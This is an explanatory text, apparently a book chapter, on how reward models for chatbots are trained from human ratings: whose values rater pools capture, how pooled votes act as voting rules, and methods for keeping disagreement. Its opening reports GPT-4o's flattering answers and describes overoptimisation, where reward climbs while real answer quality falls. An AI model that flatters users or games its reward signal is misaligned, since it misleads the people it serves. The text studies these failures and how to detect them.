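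In its announcement of the withdrawal, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and failing to account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this account, the feedback may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment, but it was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them, and training widened the gap between the two.

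This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI described it as an early assessment and published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from memory or the other changes.

### Testing the answers that training produces

A developer can check for overoptimisation by saving copies of the policy at intervals during training and having fresh raters compare each copy's answers with the original policy's answers to the same questions. If a copy's answers score 1.2 points higher than the original's, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer them about 77 per cent of the time. If raters prefer them only 60 per cent of the time, much of the apparent improvement is error. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on that 60 per cent would be about 5 percentage points,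 which is small enough to reveal the problem. If the reward keeps rising from one copy to the next while the raters' preference falls, the developer should go back to an earlier copy.

Raters who see one answer at a time might well have approved of the flattering version of GPT-4o, so some raters should read whole conversations, with instructions to look for flattery.

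## How does the choice of raters change whose values the model captures?

A developer who wants a reward model to reflect what people value has to decide which people. The *target population* is the group the model is supposed to represent, such as all adults in a country or all users of a chatbot. The raters a developer recruits are usually a small, atypical part of that group, and quality checks remove some of them.

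Both steps can change the result, as an invented example shows. A third of the target population is under 35. Seventy per cent of younger people prefer the practical answer about the silent friend to the warm one, compared with 40 per cent of older people. The developer recruits through a website where three-quarters of workers are under 35. The designers, who prefer the practical answer, then screen the recruits by comparing their choices with the designers' own labels. This screening removes 10 per cent of the people who would choose the practical answer and 40 per cent of those who would choose the warm one.

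| Group | Under 35 | Prefer the practical answer | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 33% | 50% | 0 |
| People recruited | 75% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| People who pass the test | 77% | 71% | 0.92 |

Nobody in this example made a mistake, and a reward model could fit the labels that remained after screening perfectly. The screening test worked as intended if the company wanted raters who apply its own judgement, but if it wanted to know what the population thinks, the labels are misleading because recruitment and screening turned an even split into a clear majority.

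### InstructGPT's contractors

The best-documented commercial rater pool is the group of roughly 40 contractors whose judgements trained InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The team checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers. It also asked them to write responses to sensitive prompts and graded those responses from 1 to 7, with 6 as a soft threshold. The team could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and considered their answers when hiring.

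Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 per cent each) and American (17 per cent). With 19 respondents, 22 per cent is about four people, and the contractors who did not reply may have been different. Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. The team generally told contractors to skip items outside their expertise, so specialist questions probably received fewer labels.

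Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned the tastes of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 per cent of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the models predicted a new contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would have.

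But all five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and put their questions to the same researchers in a shared chat room. Splitting such a pool can't reveal a preference that everyone in it shares. Suppose 90 per cent of the contractors prefer a secular reply to a grieving user, while the target population is evenly divided between secular and religious replies. A reward model trained on four-fifths of the contractors would learn to favour the secular reply. It would match about 90 per cent of the remaining contractors but only half of the population.

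In a second test, OpenAI hired new labelers who had not passed the screening and had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, so the screening alone is less likely to explain InstructGPT's success. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, and people who agree little about values could still prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its procedure does not guarantee alignment with any broader group.

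### What developers have disclosed since

In 2025, OpenAI published the countries and aggregate demographics of about 1,000 people who had judged chatbot answers in a public survey, and Meta described the people who had judged answers for a dataset it released for research. Neither publication describes the raters whose labels train the companies' commercial assistants, so neither replaces the kind of account OpenAI gave of InstructGPT's contractors.

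*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics, so the obstacle to disclosure isn't the lack of a place to record such information. To judge whose values a reward model reflects, outsiders would also need to know how the developer screened the raters, what instructions they received, and who remained after the quality checks.

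### PRISM: different panels pick different chatbots

Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset, discussed in the section on settled values, to show who gave each rating. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for research participants. They matched samples of at least 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. The full sample of 1,500 still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

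Before the conversations, participants rated how important different qualities were in a chatbot. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings for whether a chatbot should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. This suggests that the choice of raters matters less when testing factual writing than when testing political or personal advice, where people don't agree that they want a chatbot to share their values.

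Participants then rated answers from 21 chatbots, and the ranking depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people ranked the top ten chatbots quite differently.

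Their most informative experiment simulated giving a small panel the power to choose a chatbot for everyone. A computer drew a panel at random and found the chatbot with the highest average rating from that panel. It then calculated how much the wider population, or a group within it, liked that chatbot. After many draws, the team could compare ways of choosing the panel:

- Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that the population liked less. The sizes tested were 10, 20, 50 and 100.
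- In the US sample, panels of 100 men produced worse results for the population than representative panels of 100.
- Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to produce *better* results for the population as a whole than representative panels, but worse results for people who were not white.

An average can easily produce the last result, odd as it seems. Suppose 75 per cent of a population rates chatbot X at 70 and chatbot Y at 64, while the remaining minority rates X at 50 and Y at 64. The population's average is then 65 for X and 64 for Y. A panel drawn only from the majority will nearly always choose X, whereas a representative panel will sometimes choose Y by chance because the averages are so close. The majority panel's choices therefore score slightly higher on average across the population, even though the minority rates X 14 points below Y. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction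 would conclude that leaving the minority out was an improvement.

The chatbot that Americans chose most often won only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others selected at random, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. These chatbots date from 2023, and the study limited their answers to about 50 words, so the rankings are now out of date. But how a panel's composition affects the winner doesn't depend on those particular models.

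### Safety ratings from a balanced pool

People may also differ over whether an answer is safe. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), large, demographically balanced groups of raters judged 1,340 chatbot conversations for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of safety policy. Companies normally reduce such judgements to one label per conversation, but DICES keeps every rater's answer alongside demographic information, so researchers can check whether, say, younger women and older men reached different verdicts.

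The dataset contains more than 2.5 million ratings. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations and gave exactly 17 answers per conversation, for a total of 731,850 ratings. This is plenty of data for studying how those 123 people differ. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same differences would appear in other conversations, and the paper lists the small number of conversations as a limitation.

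The team used statistical models to estimate how raters' demographics related to their disagreements. They did not settle how a developer should act on the results, or how to tell sincere differences of belief from careless rating or badly designed questions. If older raters flagged more conversations as unsafe, for example, they might hold stricter views or might have understood "unsafe" differently.

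### Representative raters with too little to choose from

Recruiting raters carefully doesn't help if the responses they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who says he is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the chatbot produces two secular replies, religious raters can only choose the one they dislike less, and the reward model never learns that they wanted a reply that draws on faith.

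Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose from four responses to each. One response came from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three, two representing opposite values and one balanced. Most of the prompts related to two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression.

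People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all their answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expression values. By the paper's calculation, the models' scores matched only 41 per cent of people's.

That figure may overstate the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues counted people as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales. Most people's scores clustered around the middle, so many of the other 59 per cent may want balanced answers and be only slightly below the cut-off. The calculation also left out every time a participant chose the Llama response, which would widen the gap if those responses leaned the same way as the other models' answers.

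The evidence about missing options is more direct. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, on average across models. For security-related values, the figure was 30 per cent. So in about 85 per cent of cases, even a representative pool of raters could not have chosen a traditional answer.

As a simple remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write all four answers together and to make them "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for security. They also tried four ways of steering a model towards each kind of value. All four performed poorly when the candidate answers were sampled independently, including PRISM's original answers from 21 chatbots, and improved substantially when the answers came from the new prompt.

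Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement as well as averages. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, kept only the Community Alignment prompts that participants had written themselves, which left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. It describes PRISM as too small for training single-country models, too Western, and lacking in diversity of values. For the last claim it cites Zhang and colleagues, but their finding was about the similarity of the chatbots' answers. PRISM's participants could hold very different values and still have had little opportunity to show it.

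### OpenAI asks the public about its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, without reading the Spec. Three of the answers were written to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

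People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not public approval of the document. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may be between the participants and the earlier raters. If the figure refers to pairs of answers, guessing would score 50 per cent. The announcement gives no rate of agreement among the participants, so it is hard to say how close 80 per cent is to the highest achievable score.

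The participants could all read English, and OpenAI selected the prompts. According to OpenAI's follow-up post, participants also scored written criteria, with positive scores for things an answer should do and negative scores for things it should avoid. They could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so there is no way to tell whether a concern one person wrote down was widely shared.

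OpenAI adopted some of the changes the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and the company kept the authority to decide. That was probably sensible, because the sample was only 1,000 people who read English, and they had no chance to weigh one principle against another. But it gives the Spec less democratic backing than the phrase "collective alignment" suggests.

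### Whose survey answers do reward models match?

Outsiders can test a finished reward model even when its developer discloses nothing about the raters. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The models scored every answer option. Yang then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

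Suppose a survey asks whether the government does too much, about the right amount or too little, and a group splits 30, 40 and 30 per cent. A reward model gives the three answers scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, which convert to about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. Yang's measure for ordered answers is based on how far opinion would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here it gives 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

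The seven models differed considerably in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.05 for citizenship to 0.91 for income groups. The models were relatively good matches for Americans from the South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. They were relatively poor matches for people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups.

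Yang treats this pattern as evidence of social bias in the models, but the measure itself could produce some of it. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have percentages of 33–33–33 and match the group above at 0.97, better than the model with preferences. It would match any group whose answers are spread evenly and do badly with groups whose answers are concentrated at one end, as the answers of people with extreme political views often are. The scale of the scores also affects the match, because multiplying a model's unequal scores by ten would keep the answers in the same order but change the percentages greatly. Running the test on a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the group ranking doesn't depend on the model's preferences.

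Yang also tried three ways of telling the models which group to represent, such as prompting them to answer as if the respondent were female. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. A developer probably can't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters by adding a sentence to the prompt, at least with these models, which Yang tested mostly in 2024.

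When a model matches a group's opinions poorly, the cause may be the base language model rather than the developer's choice of raters. The base model may have introduced the opinion before any rater was involved, as with the different weights that Llama and Gemma give to "freedom" and "love".

### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models score paired texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some of the African American Language texts were machine translations and others were written by people, which helps rule out clumsy translation as the sole explanation for any difference.

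On average, the reward models predicted human preferences 4 per cent less accurately for the African American texts. They also often gave those texts lower scores than the mainstream versions.

Lower accuracy makes the score a poorer guide to what people want when the text is in African American Language. Lower scores for the dialect itself are a separate problem, because they reward a policy in training for avoiding it, even where the content is just as good. This second problem could do more damage, because the bias would push training in the same direction every time and wouldn't average out.

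It is unclear whether a chatbot should reply in African American Language to people who speak it. Some speakers might want this, and others might find it presumptuous or mocking. Asking speakers of the dialect would answer the question. A larger general pool of raters would include few of them, so their answers would have little effect on the average.

### Experts and lay raters

For some questions, raters' knowledge of the subject matters more than how closely they resemble the population. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria that a good answer should meet, such as telling the user to seek emergency care.

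A lay rater might prefer a calm, friendly answer that gives a dangerous dose of painkillers because she doesn't know the safe dose. A hundred lay raters could all make that mistake, and their agreement would make the label look reliable. Replacing them with physicians would correct it, but physicians have no special authority over how much a frightened patient wants to hear about her prognosis, or whether she would trade a longer life for fewer side effects. A physician's criterion about tone records one professional's view of what patients need.

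HealthBench did not ask patients to judge the answers its physicians rated, so it can't show how often patients and physicians would disagree. A study could measure this by having both groups rate the same few hundred answers, with separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone. If patients missed factual errors, the developer should use the physicians' labels for accuracy. If the groups disagreed mainly about tone, the developer would have good reason to prefer the patients' labels.

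### When two groups mean different things by "helpful"

Differences between groups' ratings are hard to interpret if the groups understand the question differently. Psychologists call a question *invariant* if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people from two groups answer it differently even when they see what it asks about the same way in the relevant respects.

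Suppose two groups rate the answers about the silent friend from 1 to 5. Everyone agrees that the practical answer deserves 5 for practicality and 2 for warmth, and that the warm answer deserves the reverse. The first group takes "helpful" to mean mostly practical, so its helpfulness rating is 80 per cent practicality and 20 per cent warmth. The second group gives practicality 20 per cent of the weight and warmth 80 per cent.

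| | Practicality | Warmth | "Helpful", first group | "Helpful", second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical answer | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Warm answer | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

With equal numbers of raters from each group, both answers average 3.5. If 80 per cent of raters come from the first group, the practical answer leads by 4.0 to 3.0. The reward model would then appear to have learned that practical answers are more helpful, but its scores would mostly reflect the first group's larger share of the raters.

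To detect this, a researcher can compare raters from the two groups who gave an answer the same scores for practicality and warmth. If their "helpful" ratings still differ, as 4.4 and 2.6 do here, the groups are using the word differently. This comparison requires separate ratings of practicality and warmth, because a single question about helpfulness gives no way to match the raters. The researcher should also check that both groups mean the same thing by "practical" and "warm".

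Researchers usually test invariance in stages:

1. *Configural invariance*: the same questions go together in each group, so that practicality and warmth both contribute to helpfulness.
2. *Metric invariance*: they contribute with the same weights. The example fails here.
3. *Scalar invariance*: people who see an answer the same way also give it the same rating on average, so that neither group is simply more generous.

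Pairwise comparisons avoid one of these failures. If one group rates everything a point higher, the extra point cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers. But comparisons don't correct for different weights, because the groups in the example would still choose different answers.

Rating practicality and warmth separately, as Coyne proposes, would remove the ambiguity but not the disagreement, since the second group may really want warmth when a friend goes silent. But the developer would then choose the weights openly, instead of letting them depend on who happened to sign up. The problem is harder across languages. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators for their survey, but even a good translation of "helpful" can have different associations in Hindi and French.

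### What demographic traits can and can't predict

Individuals vary too much for a developer to recruit by quota and treat each person as a representative of a group. In each of the five countries Zhang and colleagues studied, a substantial share of people fell in every combination of the two value scales, so knowing that someone is Brazilian or French does little to predict which answer they will choose. In PRISM, people still differed when they asked almost the same question, and one cluster of prompts about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that demographic, social and behavioural traits explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in people's labels in existing datasets on subjective questions.

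A trait that explains very little about individual raters' choices can still change the overall preference a developer measures. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second prefer answer A. Group membership explains only 4 per cent of the variance in people's choices, and guessing a person's choice from their group would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. But a developer who recruited only from the first group would find a 60–40 majority for A, even though the population as a whole is evenly split.

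Quotas can therefore help correct averages, but they are a poor way to predict what a particular person wants. For the same reason, a reward model that adjusts its scores to a user's age or nationality would often be wrong about what that user prefers. The user's earlier choices would probably be a better guide.

Quotas also work only for the traits they cover. A census-matched sample from a website for paid studies has the right proportions of women and older people, but everyone in it chose to do online tasks for money. If an older person on that site has more in common with younger users than with other people her age, recruiting more people like her won't help. Developers would do better to set quotas for traits that predict answers to their questions. For advice about grief, that might be religious belief rather than gender. A small pilot study could show which traits those are.

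Comparing groups also takes more people than developers might expect. With 100 raters in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Dividing each group by age and education would leave too few people in each subgroup to draw reliable conclusions.

After the quality checks, the developer should recount the raters in each group. If checks for consistency or agreement removed 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, someone should read a sample of the rejected labels before training begins. Careless answers can be left out, but if the rejected raters gave sensible reasons for unpopular choices, the filter is removing opinions the developer set out to collect.

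## What happens to disagreement when ratings are pooled into one score?

Even if the raters are perfectly representative, a developer still has to combine their conflicting votes into one score per answer. An ordinary reward model does this during training, using a rule that few developers choose deliberately. That rule can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer another.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

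Suppose that 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, so A would win a series of two-way votes. A *Borda count*, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century, instead adds up the share of votes that each answer wins against each rival:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
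|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B comes first because everyone prefers it to C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. In this example, the fitted scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C. They imply that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. No set of scores fits all three votes, because A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C would need equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C.

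Raters who know the rule have a reason to misreport their views. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90, C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the size of the majority. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. A wins both of its votes and comes first. Taking majority votes, which looks like noise removal, has therefore changed which answer the policy will learn to give.

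### The result depends on which answers get compared

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data, a separate score for every answer, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues give a version for other sampling methods, in which an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer drawn from the same source. Suppose a chatbot produces A and B equally often and C more rarely, and raters compare two answers drawn independently. The model ranks A first if C makes up less than 10 per cent of the answers and B first if C makes up more, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

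Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a sample can easily over-represent some answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This keeps scores stable when near-copies are added, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in survey data. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center questions, then calculated Borda rankings under different ways of sampling the options. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20 per cent), and the top option could change for 136. They didn't test trained reward models, but their calculations show that the effect can occur with preferences estimated from real survey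 data.

A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters score all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can cause a worse failure. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model may rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons can get that one wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

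### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy averaged over all raters doesn't show who the errors fall on. In the example above, with each pair tested equally often, two possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Raters who put A first (55%) | Raters who put B first (45%) | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (the fitted model) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| A, B, C (majority vote) | 100% | 33% | 70% |

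A developer who picked the more accurate ranking would choose the one that gets two out of three comparisons wrong for nearly half the raters.

Easy comparisons can almost completely hide a model's failure to predict a minority group's preferences. Suppose the minority casts 20 per cent of the votes in a test, and the two groups prefer different answers on 30 per cent of the pairs. Where the groups agree, the model matches 85 per cent of all votes. Where they disagree, it matches 80 per cent of the majority's votes and 20 per cent of the minority's. Its overall accuracy is still about 80 per cent.

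Developers should report accuracy separately for each group and for pairs with different levels of disagreement. Beside each figure, they should give the highest accuracy a single score could reach, which is 55 per cent on a pair that splits raters 55–45. Low accuracy for the minority on contested pairs may reflect a choice about whom to satisfy that better training could not avoid, whereas low accuracy on pairs where the groups agree is model error. A report by age and gender would still miss a minority defined by religion if nobody asked raters about their religion.

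### Five ways to keep more of the disagreement

Each of these methods needs different information about the raters and a different test:

| Method | What the developer must know | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Each rater's traits, and how common those traits are in the target population | Match with votes from a fresh representative sample |
| Distribution of scores | Nothing about individual raters | Match between predicted and real splits of opinion |
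| Jury learning | Who gave each label, and the traits used to fill the jury | Match with real panels of the same make-up |
| Per-rater calibration | Who gave each rating, with several ratings per person | Error on the same person's other ratings |
| Personalised reward model | Each user's earlier choices or stated wishes | Accuracy on that user's later choices, compared with a common score |

*Reweighting* multiplies each rater's influence on training by her group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the previous section's invented example, people under 35 were a third of the population but three-quarters of the recruits, so their weight would be 0.44 and older people's 2.67. These weights restore the population's even split between the practical and the warm answer. Reweighting reduces precision, since 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 519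 votes from a balanced sample.

Reweighting can't undo the screening test in that example, because the test removed more people who liked the warm answer from both age groups. The practical answer would still get 59 per cent of the weighted result. The fitted model also still ranks answers by Borda count, now for the reweighted population, so a minority outvoted because it is small stays outvoted. Coyne suggests that giving a group extra weight may be justified when raters supply evidence or hold authority, but probably not when they stand in for the designers.

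*Distributional* reward models predict a spread of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and fits them with this formula, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The other assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It could fit the example exactly by giving B a score of 2, C a score of 1, and A a 55 per cent chance of 3 and a 45 per cent chance of 0. The developer then has to decide how to turn these probabilities into a ranking. Ranking by the median puts A first, while ranking cautiously, by each answer's worst likely score, puts A last. The average doesn't give a reliable ranking, because comparisons reveal only the order of the scores, and A's high score could be 30 instead of 3 and fit the example equally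 well.

To test whether the method detects hidden disagreement, the team used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. In the first version of the model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. In the second version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but 0.53 was the share for the combined data in the first and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, so the figure is useful only for comparing datasets under the same model.

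Using the predicted spread also reduced errors on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. Ranking by the lowest 1 per cent of the predicted spread cut this to 13 per cent in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. The team did not train a policy with these scores. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method finds disagreements about values. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees, or whether the raters were just careless.

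*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label an item. The developer then specifies the makeup of the jury, for instance six people who have experienced online harassment and six who haven't. The system draws raters who fit, predicts their labels and combines them. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the result depends on which raters are drawn.

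The simulated jurors have to differ from one another as real ones do. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would call a comment acceptable, and the model is given only a juror's group. If it predicts each juror's most likely vote, all six jurors from that group vote "acceptable", and a divided group looks unanimous. Drawing each vote at random, with a 60 per cent chance of "acceptable", avoids this. The developer should therefore check both the accuracy of individual votes and whether real panels with the same make-up reach similar verdicts by similar margins. Kirk and colleagues' simulated panels support the premise that a jury's composition can change the result, but because they used people's actual ratings, they can't show whether predicted votes are good enough to replace real ones.

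*Per-rater calibration* corrects for how individuals use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with an ordinary reward model and fits a line for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset captures how generous she is, and the slope how strongly her ratings respond to the score. With few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so PEBS moves them towards the average rater's values. It gives the rater's own estimate this weight:

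weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of her estimate)

Suppose offsets vary between raters with a variance of 100, and one rater appears to score everything 20 points above average. If the estimate of her offset also has a sampling variance of 100, PEBS gives it a weight of 0.5 and uses an offset of 10 points. If more ratings reduce the sampling variance to 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the offset to 16.

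For 1,394 raters from PRISM, using one line for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100 on unseen ratings. PEBS reduced this to 23.3, a gain of 8.6 per cent. The gain was still 7.6 per cent when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. PEBS needs about five ratings per person, and with three it did worse than the common line. Demographic traits could not replace individual ratings, since only gender, out of six traits, had a statistically clear effect, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets.

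Most of the gain comes from the offset. Correcting it alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, and some of this benefit appears even when the reward scores are scrambled. The method therefore mostly learns how generous each rater is. It can't learn that two people prefer different answers, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with and without PEBS.

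Raj also reports that moving estimates towards the average helped in 72 per cent of cases and hurt in 28 per cent, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters, because the adjustment may reduce real differences in how they use the scale. In a side test that grouped ratings by prompt instead of by rater, the error more than doubled with two of four base models. This is a single-author workshop paper, and another method, P-GenRM, had a lower error on the same PRISM test. PEBS is therefore best treated as a low-effort correction for developers to try on their own data.

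*Personalised reward models* can change how answers are ranked. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring a hidden variable for each user and making both the reward model and the policy depend on it. The reward model could then rank the warm answer first for one user and the practical one first for another. The evidence so far is mixed. On Personalized RewardBench, such models scored below a general-purpose judge, though they had little to learn from in that test.

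A developer can also average personalised models into a common score. Shirali and colleagues recommend this because developers can't infer average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons. If raters split 50–50, they may all be nearly indifferent, or half may love the answer that the other half hates. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these populations apart under some conditions, so developers can pool ratings better if they record who gave each label. However, in a Bradley-Terry model, a large score gap means that a person chooses consistently. If the developer treats the gap as a sign that the person cares a great deal, the most consistent raters will count for more than the rest.

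### The social-choice argument

Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, should guide the use of conflicting human feedback. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if raters disagree because of their values, the reward model has no shared right answer to estimate. Pooling their ratings into a single score then applies some voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Researchers have studied such rules for centuries, so developers can decide which properties they want, such as respecting unanimous preferences or ignoring duplicate options, and choose a rule accordingly.

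An election has a fixed list of candidates, but in reward modelling a chatbot's possible answers form a vast space that changes during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this contrast to Dai and Fleisig. Theorems about a short list of answers don't automatically apply to answers that no rater has seen.

Group preferences can also form a cycle, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Matching each result would require a score gap of 0.69, but A can't be above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting single score rates all three equally and predicts 50–50 for every pair.

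Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect this problem to the features from which a reward model computes its score. They prove that the model's avoidable loss, compared with a predictor that knows every pair's true split, has two parts:

avoidable loss = information lost by the features + disagreement that no single score can fit

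If the features can't distinguish A, B and C, the model predicts 50–50 because the information is lost. It still predicts 50–50 when the features distinguish all three perfectly, because of the circle. The loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, so better features only move it from the first part to the second.

In tests on simulated data and on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as the features became richer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. If richer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, as the theory assumes, a model using them can always reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its best possible total can't be worse. The increases in the total therefore probably come from imperfect fitting or from limits on the allowed scores, and are a poor reason to prefer crude features.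 The tests still give good reason not to expect a larger reward model to resolve disagreements between people. Circles may also be uncommon in practice, as they were among the professional designers in *TASTE*.

Instead of using scores, *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. For the circle above, the policy would give each answer a third of the time. For the 55–45 split at the start of this section, it would always give A.

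### Is one common score good enough?

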